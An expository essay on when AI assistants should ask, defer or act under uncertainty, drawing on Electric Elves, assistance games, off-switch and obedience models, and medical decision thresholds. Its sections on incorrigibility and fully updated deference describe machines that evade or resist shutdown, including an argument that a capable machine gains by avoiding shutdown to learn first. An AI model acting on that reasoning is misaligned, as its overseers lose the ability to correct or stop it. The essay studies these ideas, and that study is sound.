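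The argument for waiting depends on whether the assistant will learn anything in the meantime. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built. That assumption holds for a meeting that the organiser will confirm tomorrow, but not for a traveller who has never thought about fares and will form an opinion only on seeing a booking. An assistant that waits for that traveller's preferences will learn nothing.

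Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. The OECD notes that both sides of a decision may have irreversible consequences, since the benefits forgone may be as unrecoverable as the money spent. Suppose there is no hourly loss, but the train may sell out before the traveller replies, which would leave the trip worth nothing. Buying now is worth 8. Waiting for a perfect answer is worth 9, net of the interruption, if a seat is still available, and −1 if it isn't. The assistant should therefore wait only if the chance of selling out is below 10%.

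### When the human does not answer

A research group at the University of Southern California had trouble with unanswered questions when it used software to manage the group's meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves, which gave each researcher an agent called Friday. Friday tracked its user's whereabouts, rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change how much it decides for itself, for example by handing a decision to its user or taking it back.

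The first version of Friday learned from past examples which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. After leaving a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room while Friday waited for its user to say whether they were coming.

The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday would act on its own. This worked better until they ran the system around the clock. When one user did not reply in time, Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another timeout, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. On other occasions, an agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and an agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

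The time limit solved the waiting problem by forcing Friday to make decisions it was bad at, since an agent's guess doesn't improve when time runs out. Friday had no way to account for the size of a possible mistake and get more time when a mistake would be serious.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of steps. The agent might ask the user and wait five minutes, then postpone the meeting by a quarter of an hour, ask again, and finally decide for itself. To compare strategies, the agent needs four things:

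- how good each party's decision is likely to be
- how likely the user is to reply by any given time
- how fast the cost of waiting grows
- what a postponement costs and how much time it buys

The agent should take control back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the user's decision would be better than its own. If each minute of waiting does no more harm than the last and the user remains as likely as ever to reply, that point never comes. The assistant should therefore keep waiting for the traveller with the three-hour average once it has asked. In a meeting room, the harm grows faster as the wait goes on, because each minute annoys everyone present a little more than the one before.

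Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they would present. With these figures, the model's recommendations differ greatly between meetings. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scores 14.8, asking first and then deciding if no reply comes scores 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scores −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both score 14.6, so asking has no benefit. Postponing a meeting helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because users who reply quickly don't need the extra time and those who hardly ever reply are unlikely to do so even with it.

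The new version planned its steps with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when each one affects what may happen next. Users could also set rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime. Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. For most users, the agents initiated at least half of the postponements. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier disasters, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly asking the user a few minutes too early.

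The trial is weak evidence of how much time the agents saved, because the users were the research group that built the system and there was no comparison group. It is much better evidence of what goes wrong. Even with the improved agents, some people began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and moved the meeting.

In simulations, Scerri et al. also found that as they increased the harm from keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked more often at first and then less often. When waiting does little harm, Friday's own mistakes do little harm too, so it can decide alone. When waiting does a great deal of harm, the risk of a slow reply is too great. Asking is most useful in between, so high stakes alone don't determine whether an agent should ask.

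### One person, many agents

Electric Elves gave each person one agent. People now run several at once, and a question from one agent can delay the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with agents that each handle a purchase for the same manager. Each agent is missing one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In every period it can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing suppliers' prices. It can also ask the manager, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. While a question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

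Searching becomes less promising with every failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p·s·(1 − s)^k / (1 − p + p·(1 − s)^k)

With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and 4% after four.

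For an agent with no other work left, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask the manager. That number depends on the cost of notifying the manager. Wang and colleagues give an example in which each period of delay costs 1, the manager's effort in answering costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. If the notification costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search. The number of failed searches rises to three at a notification cost of 8 and to six at a cost of 60.

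A second threshold says when to stop searching after asking. Another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (cost of answering + expected cost of waiting for the manager) > cost of a search

In the example, while the manager is away, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. The notification cost doesn't affect this limit because the agent has already incurred it.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask sooner. A busy agent has to put its work aside to search, but if it asks, the manager can answer while it works. An idle agent has no work to interrupt, so it loses nothing by searching first. In one of their examples, one extra unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking and raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the manager has to answer. An agent that asks more often may therefore be using the manager's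 time well, which is another reason not to penalise agents for every question.

The order of answers also depends on the other tasks in the queue. Suppose task A is urgent and its agent will probably find the requirement in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. Now add task C, which only the manager can resolve. The manager should now answer B first and let A's agent search, because if that search succeeds, the manager is free to deal with C. A priority score calculated for each task separately therefore can't give the right order in both cases.

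Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the minimum. That average was 18% lower than under a rule of always asking, and 29% lower than under a rule of working until stuck, searching once and then asking. It was only 1.1% lower than with agents that weigh their own searches and questions sensibly but ignore one another, though the gap grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks. Most of the benefit in small groups thus comes from each agent making a sensible decision about its own task.

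They also ran the policies with language model agents choosing suppliers. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination lowered costs by an average of 11% compared with agents that ignored one another, but the results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, coordination made no difference.

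The agents in this model can never act on a guess, and every answer they receive is correct. The model therefore applies to an agent that must know the requirement before acting, such as one that cannot choose a supplier without a delivery limit. It can't be used to decide whether the ticket assistant should ask or simply buy. Wang and colleagues identify guessing, which risks having to redo the work, as a gap for later research.

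### When an answer comes too late

Delay can also do harm in long tasks, because an agent that keeps working while a question is open may build on a wrong assumption. Even a perfect answer may then come too late to help much. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by controlling when agents received the missing information.

The researchers used 84 tasks with something important removed from the instructions. The missing piece could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. For each model and task, they counted how many actions the model took with full instructions, then sent the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The agents could not ask for it. For comparison, other runs had full instructions from the start or never received the missing information.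 The experiment included more than 6,000 runs, using four models from late 2025.

The tasks came from three existing tests. MCP-Atlas involves short jobs with software tools, SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing code, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Test and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
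|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools: goal | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Software tools: input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Software tools: constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Software tools: context | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Code repair: goal | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Code repair: input | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Code repair: constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Code repair: context | 75 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 67 |

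The clearest result was for goals in the software-tool tasks. Learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but success fell to 50% by the 30% mark, and by the 70% mark the information was useless. In one task, a user wanted data for a spreadsheet as CSV, a plain table. Without further guidance, models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When they were told early that the user wanted CSV, they produced the right file. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to throw away several steps, and at 90% all three had finished the wrong file.

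Missing inputs did less damage over time, probably because agents can find some of them by exploring. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look. The software-tool tasks are uninformative about constraints because models did no better with full instructions than without the constraint. The context figures come from only 5 and 12 combinations of model and task, too few to support a conclusion.

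Gulati and colleagues' figures do not support the general claim in their abstract that information arriving after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than never receiving it. The claim fits missing inputs in the software-tool tasks, where the success rate was 25% with very late information and 33% with none. In code repair, however, even very late information about goals, inputs or constraints was better than none. The samples are small here too, at 18 to 31 combinations per row, and some code-repair agents did better when told 10% of the way through than with full instructions, probably by chance or because the message was more conspicuous.

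Agents that received the message later had done more work that a fully instructed agent would not have done. In the office tasks, the share of such work rose from zero when the message came at the 10% mark to 22% at the 90% mark. Some of that work was useful exploration, so these figures overstate the waste. The experiment also delivered the information without interrupting anyone, so it measures how the value of an answer declines during a task but not the burden on the user. A developer would still have to subtract that burden before deciding when an agent should ask.

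Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions of office work. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models asked about goals much too late. The software-tool results make that plausible, but in the office tasks, agents that started without the goal succeeded only 8% to 12% of the time no matter when they received it, and agents with full instructions succeeded only 20% of the time. The office agents mostly failed for other reasons, and would probably still have failed if they had asked earlier.

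## Uncertainty about what the person wants

So far the traveller has only answered questions. People also show an assistant how they like things done, give it orders, correct it and stop it, and how they do so depends on how they expect the assistant to interpret their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a model that covers all of these interactions. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game.

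An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player and how those actions change the world. A reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) gives the reward that both players receive when the human does a_H and the machine does a_R in state s, where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value of θ.

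Older methods for learning preferences assumed that the machine watches a person who works efficiently and ignores the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that working efficiently can be a bad way to teach. In one of their examples, a human makes two items of stationery, and then a robot chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

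Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot starts out thinking every value equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns from this only that θ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot can take this as a sign that they value both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward is enough to motivate the human to teach and the robot to learn.

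### The gain from deference

Deference means leaving a decision to a human instead of acting on one's own estimate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), using a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action but does not know its utility U for the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. A traveller who can veto a proposed booking is in the same position as the human with the switch.

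A human who judges perfectly approves the action when U is above zero and vetoes it otherwise. The gain from deference is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of the action if the human vetoes it whenever U is negative. The second is the expected value of the better option, acting or doing nothing, given the robot's current beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

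If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, acting has an expected utility of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, for an expected utility of 9, which is 0.5 more than acting.

Now suppose the human wrongly approves or rejects an action 10% of the time. The good action goes ahead with probability 0.9 × 0.9, which contributes 8.1. The bad one goes ahead with probability 0.1 × 0.1, which subtracts 0.05. Deferring is now worth 8.05, so the robot should act. Nearly all of the loss comes from wrongful vetoes, because good actions are much more common here than bad ones.

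| Utility of the bad outcome | Best choice without the human | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 8.5 (act) | 9 | 8.05 | 5.3% |
| −50 | 4 (act) | 9 | 7.6 | 36% |
| −100 | 0 (do nothing) | 9 | 7.1 | 47% |

The value of the human's time must also be subtracted from these figures. In the first row, deferring to a perfect judge is worthwhile only if the interruption takes up time worth less than 0.5. If the judge errs 2% of the time, the limit falls to 0.31. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that once messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain about the person's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who want to keep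 supervising the robot should not penalise it for contacting them.

People don't err at a constant rate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of utility U go ahead, and its slope π′ measures how strongly approval depends on how good the action is. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the off switch were triggered at random. Deference is worthwhile when the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement together outweigh that loss. It is not worthwhile for a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, because the car knows what it is supposed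 to do and the toddler's use of an off switch would depend little on how well the car was driving.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in that analysis deliberately picks the worse option, which real people seldom do.

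In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot more uncertain about what the person wanted strengthened its incentive to defer. But the robot became less useful once its uncertainty exceeded what the evidence justified, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Deferring and taking advice

An assistant can also ask for the human's opinion and keep the decision for itself. In the first row of the table, with a judge who errs 10% of the time, the action is still as likely to be good as bad after a veto. Its expected utility is then 2.5, so the assistant would go ahead anyway. Since the opinion doesn't change the decision, it neither helps nor harms. Deferring to the same judge lowers expected utility by 0.45, because the assistant has promised to obey a veto that it has good reason to doubt.

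In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses this difference to argue that the value of free information does not guarantee deference. In Neth's example, an assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks its utility for her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. Deferring to Alice would have an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer were always right, so an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make booking at once better. Such errors could come from a bad connection, or from Alice misleading Rob or herself about what she wants.

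Whether Rob should defer depends heavily on how confident Rob is. In an earlier version of the example, from Stuart Russell, the utility ranges from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18, and by the same arithmetic Alice could be wrong 30% of the time and still be worth deferring to. Neth's result therefore applies mainly to assistants that are already fairly confident. The off-switch game also assumes that their confidence is justified, which it may not be.

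### Orders and inferred preferences

A traveller tells the assistant to book the 9:40, although the 9:10 is cheaper and faster. If the traveller misread the timetable, the assistant would serve them better by booking the 9:10. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on them.

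If its model of the person is correct, a robot that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants provably does at least as well as one that simply obeys. It does better if the person sometimes gives a poor order, because a single mistaken order has little weight against many sensible ones. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who gave worse orders eventually had more to gain from such a robot, but they waited longer for the benefit because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

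The result can reverse when the model is wrong. The traveller may want the 9:40 because a friend is boarding it at York. An assistant that considers only price and speed can't represent that reason, so it will attribute the order to carelessness. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

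Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice that its model is missing features. The robot estimates the person's preferences as those that make the orders so far most probable. With a good model, some set of preferences can explain almost any single order, so the robot should nearly always follow the first order it receives. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have followed each one had it come first. If the answer is not close to always, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

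A check like this catches only the kind of error it was designed for. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign in place of a minus in its program, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. It takes the gamble whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. Averaged over all games, the resulting −50 outcomes lose 2.5 per game, more than the human can gain from all the other outcomes. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants does not help, because the error is in a part of the program about which it has no uncertainty.

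Carey then adds a fixed rule that the robot always shuts down when told to. The human now has a strategy worth 0.9. Such a rule requires programmers to get only one small component right, instead of the whole model of human preferences. But if the faulty robot can avoid receiving the order, it does so, and the human loses again.

### When the machine has little left to learn

In the formula, the gain from deference shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, until the smallest human error or interruption makes it negative. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, objects on this basis to relying on uncertainty to keep machines under control. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research centre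 at Berkeley.

Suppose a machine thinks that any of three goals could be the right one, and has begun to pursue the first when its programmers try to shut it down. If the machine believes that they know the right goal, it will take the attempt as evidence against the first, and may prefer to let them shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves. But it could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue whichever goal looks best. A machine more capable than its programmers may expect a better result that way. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start, while it is still uncertain.

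Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They write that if the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

One reply is that a machine should defer less once it has learned the right thing. An assistant that has booked fifty trips and knows which fare the traveller wants should stop asking. On this view, the danger comes from a machine that considers the wrong candidates for what the person wants or misreads its evidence, which is the faulty-model problem that Milli and Carey describe. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't reduce the danger, because nobody knows how to specify a set of candidates that is sure to include what people really want. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips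 in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour, so learning more would settle the colour without changing the plan.

Another reply is that an assistant may not finish learning what people want for a long time. Travellers change jobs, have children and develop back problems, so what they wanted last year is an imperfect guide to what they want this year. Researchers can also improve the model of human preferences as machines improve. This reply is persuasive for an assistant that books trains, but less so for a system that could predict people's choices better than they could themselves.

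Arbital also points out that the argument holds only if the candidate goals conflict. If one outcome is close to best under all of them, the machine can simply bring it about.

The objection is most serious when a machine accepts being stopped only because it is uncertain about what the person wants, but a designer does not have to rely on that uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking a shutdown order above every task, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. An assistant could then ask less as it learns and still stop when told. This is close to Carey's fixed rule, and Carey's warning applies to any version that governs only what the machine does after it receives the order, because the machine might avoid receiving it.

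### Acting as a way of learning

An assistant can act without asking first and learn from the traveller's correction. Suppose the operator lets customers change a new booking free of charge, and the assistant is 80% sure which fare is right. The right fare is worth 10 to the traveller, and answering a question or correcting a mistake each subtracts 1. Asking first gives 9. Buying the likelier fare gives 10 if it is right and 9 if the traveller has to correct it, an average of 9.8. Buying first is better because only travellers with the wrong fare have to correct it, whereas every traveller would have to answer the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build the same comparison into REVOIR, an assistant based on assistance games.

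The traveller has to notice the mistake, however. If an unnoticed wrong fare is worth 0, buying first is better only if travellers notice at least 56% of the wrong fares. An assistant that treats silence as approval will also count unnoticed mistakes as correct choices, and grow more confident each time it repeats them.

Corrections can fail too if the machine misreads them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. One possible target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The human wants the first shape, but the robot assigns the second a higher probability.

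A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone will treat a block at the side as weak evidence for the first shape, because someone who wanted that shape would certainly place it there and someone who wanted the second would do so half the time. If b is the robot's initial belief in the first shape, its belief after seeing the side block is 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, this is below one half, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the second shape, even if the human wants the first. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and completes the same wrong shape, so the human cannot prevent the mistake.

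The robot can avoid this by treating the human's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have started with the top block just as easily, and the robot would then have known what to do. By starting at the side, the human shows that they want the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a robot that reasons this way can be corrected whatever it believed at first. The proof assumes ideally rational players and covers tasks in which each goal has its own signal and sending it takes no extra effort. Real users may not know that the assistant is reading their choices as signals, so an assistant that draws strong conclusions from a casual click could be wrong more often than one that draws weak ones.

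When the assistant can't yet tell what the person wants, it can often do the work that every interpretation shares. At the start of the block game, both shapes include a block on top of the first one and another beside it, so the robot can safely place either. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues gave the example of a robot that can make pie dough before it knows which filling the person wants. The traveller's assistant can likewise choose the train, fill in the passenger's details and leave the fare until last. This makes delay less harmful while a question is open, provided that the early steps suit every interpretation. Reserving a seat, for example, doesn't suit them all if only one of the fares allows it.

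### People with unusual preferences

An assistant that fills gaps with typical preferences will be right for most people but repeatedly wrong for the same minority. Suppose 90% of travellers want the cheap fare and the rest need a flexible one. The right fare scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 1.5. Buying everyone the cheap fare gives an average of 9, while asking everyone first gives 8.5. An assistant that maximises the average will therefore never ask, and the travellers who need flexibility will get 0 instead of 8.5.

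In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study the trade-off between the burden on users and how well the result represents their preferences. In their model, a person's preferences are correlated, so the system can infer some from others, but its inferences may favour the majority. They show that asking for more information before producing an answer can reduce this bias, and work out how much it is best to ask.

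When preferences are correlated, the assistant may also need to ask some people more questions than others. Suppose half of the travellers who request step-free access want the flexible fare. For them a perfect answer is worth 5, compared with 1 for travellers in general, so the assistant should ask them and guess for the rest. This gives people with unusual needs better tickets, but they also have to answer more questions than everyone else. Remembering their answers would spare them some of these questions.

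Designers are more likely to overlook a need that few users have, so a feature missing from the model makes matters worse for the same people. The assistant then guesses wrongly and may also treat the user's objection as a mistake, as in Milli and colleagues' simulations.

### Options a person cannot rank

All of these models assume that the person could rank any two options if asked. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people often can't. For example, a traveller might be choosing between a cheap train that leaves at dawn and an expensive one that lets them take their daughter to school first. They may have no fixed rate at which to trade money for time with their family.

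Someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may give more weight to money on one day and to family on another. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person, though perfectly rational, will look like someone who makes random errors. A robot then has less reason to defer to that person, and a robot that doesn't track its own uncertainty has no reason to defer at all. The problem already affects language models, because developers commonly train them on choices between two answers and don't let the people choosing say that the answers can't be compared.

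They propose letting people say so and having the robot learn several utility functions for each person instead of one. The robot then treats one option as better than another only if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. If neither option is better by this test, they write that the robot "remains undecided, no action is taken".

An assistant that followed this rule could not take most useful actions. If a proposal is equally likely to be better or worse than the present situation on each of several independent counts, it has a one in four chance of being better on both of two counts, but only a one in 32 chance of being better on all of five. Almost every purchase is worse than not buying on at least one count, because it costs money. Doing nothing also has drawbacks, since the traveller who gets no ticket keeps the money but misses the meeting.

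An assistant can still act on incomplete preferences. They rule out any option that is worse than another on every count, and the assistant needs a further rule to choose among the rest. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people also decide this way, narrowing the choice to the options that no other option beats, then picking one by some other criterion or even at random. An assistant could pick the option that is easiest to change later, or show the traveller both trains and the trade-off between them.

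Which of these is better depends on how much the traveller could lose. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish options that are each better in different ways from options so similar that the person can't tell them apart, such as two seats a row from each other. The assistant should choose the seat itself, because a wrong choice loses almost nothing. With the two trains, the traveller could lose something they care about a good deal either way. Asking repeatedly which train they prefer won't uncover a settled preference, because they don't have one. But if there is time, the assistant can let them decide whether to give up the money or the morning.

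## What medicine has learned about waiting and delay

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient before they are sure what is wrong and gathering more information. Tests can do harm, and some diseases get worse during the wait. Researchers have also run large trials in which they randomly assigned people to early or late treatment and compared how many died.

### When to treat, test or do nothing

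In 1975 the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, if no further test is available. Let b be what a sick patient gains from treatment, and l what a healthy patient loses from it through side effects and expense. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected gain of p·b − (1 − p)·l, and not treating has a gain of 0. The two are equal when

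p = l / (l + b)

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating now is better than not treating. If treating a sick patient gains 9 units of benefit and treating a healthy one loses 1, the threshold is 10%.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds testing to the choice between treating and doing nothing. When a test is available, the doctor needs two thresholds for the probability of disease, much like LookOut's. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

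Both thresholds come from the expected gain of testing. Let Se be the share of sick people in whom the test correctly finds the disease, Sp the share of healthy people it correctly clears, and c the cost of the test, including any harm it does. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, testing has an expected gain of

p·Se·b − (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)·l − c

The lower threshold is the probability at which this equals 0, the gain from doing nothing. The upper threshold is the probability at which it equals the gain from treating everyone. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the solutions:

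lower = ((1 − Sp)·l + c) / ((1 − Sp)·l + Se·b)

upper = (Sp·l − c) / (Sp·l + (1 − Se)·b)

Suppose the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and using it subtracts 0.1 from the expected gain. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, the expected gain from testing is 8.2p − 0.2, which is positive when p is above 2.4%. The expected gain from treating without a test is 10p − 1, which is higher than the gain from testing when p is above 44%. The doctor should therefore do nothing below 2.4%, test between 2.4% and 44%, and treat at once above 44%.

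Above a 44% probability of disease, the doctor should treat without testing, even though a patient just above that level is more likely to be healthy than sick. At 50%, a negative result would lower the probability only to 10%, which is the treatment threshold. Above 50%, the doctor would treat whatever the result, so the test would be useless even if it had no downside. Between 44% and 50%, the result could change the treatment, but the expected benefit is too small to justify the 0.1 lost by testing.

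The thresholds change a great deal with the condition. The table uses the same test, with the same cost, for three treatments.

| Gain from treating the sick | Loss from treating the well | Treatment threshold without a test | Range in which to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 2.4% to 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 56% to 98% |

Malaria is close to the first row because it can kill quickly. Chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung is closer to the last because it is so toxic. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these examples to explain why doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

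Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, applies the method to a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. He estimates that a clot kills 10% of patients if untreated and 2% if treated with blood thinners, which also kill 1% of people who have no clot. Treatment therefore saves 8 in 100 people with a clot and kills 1 in 100 without one, which puts the treatment threshold at an 11% probability of a clot. An X-ray of the veins could diagnose a clot almost perfectly, but Habbema assumes that it kills 2 in 1,000 people. Because of that risk, the X-ray is worth doing only when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

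### Where doctors set the threshold

Doctors do not always use the thresholds these formulas give. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies. For patients whose sputum looks clear under the microscope, calculations from the risks of the disease and the drugs put the treatment threshold at about a 2% to 3% probability of TB. Most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%.

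Mistaken beliefs about the risks probably don't explain the gap. In a small study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the formula gave a threshold of 2.8% with the participants' own risk estimates and 2.7% with figures from published research, yet their intuitive threshold was 52.5%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors regard a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. They also mention pressure on scarce resources, which the simplest calculations leave out.

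Doctors do take urgency into account. In another of the five studies, South African researchers gave doctors hypothetical cases of patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis, and worked out the doctors' treatment thresholds from their choices. The threshold was 3.4% for unstable hospital patients and about 80% for stable ones. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the threshold also changes as a patient improves or deteriorates, so a decision not to treat on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday even without a new test result.

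### Watchful waiting

Sometimes waiting is the best test available. In watchful waiting, doctors hold off on treatment while they monitor the patient, and begin it if agreed signs appear. Doctors also use the terms active monitoring and active surveillance, often when the monitoring is closer.

Monitoring and triggers distinguish this policy from neglect. AKIKI, a French trial of when to start dialysis, set specific triggers in its protocol. According to *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, doctors in the waiting group were to start dialysis if a patient passed little or no urine for more than 72 hours, if potassium in the blood rose above 6 mmol per litre, if the blood became too acidic, or if fluid filled the lungs, among other signs. A doctor who puts off dialysis without such triggers may notice the danger only when the patient collapses.

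The threshold arithmetic shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that waiting will reveal who needs treatment, but that the delay loses a fraction d of the benefit for those who do, and that monitoring costs m. Compared with treating everyone now, waiting spares the healthy an unnecessary treatment. It is better if

(1 − p)·l − m > p·b·d

If treatment has a benefit of 9 for patients who need it and a harm of 1 for those who don't, and monitoring has a harm of 0.1, then waiting is better for a patient with a 30% chance of needing treatment when the delay loses less than 22% of the benefit. For a patient with a 60% chance, the delay must lose less than 6%. Trials of waiting can help estimate how many people never need the treatment and how much the others lose by having it late.

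### Prostate cancer and dialysis

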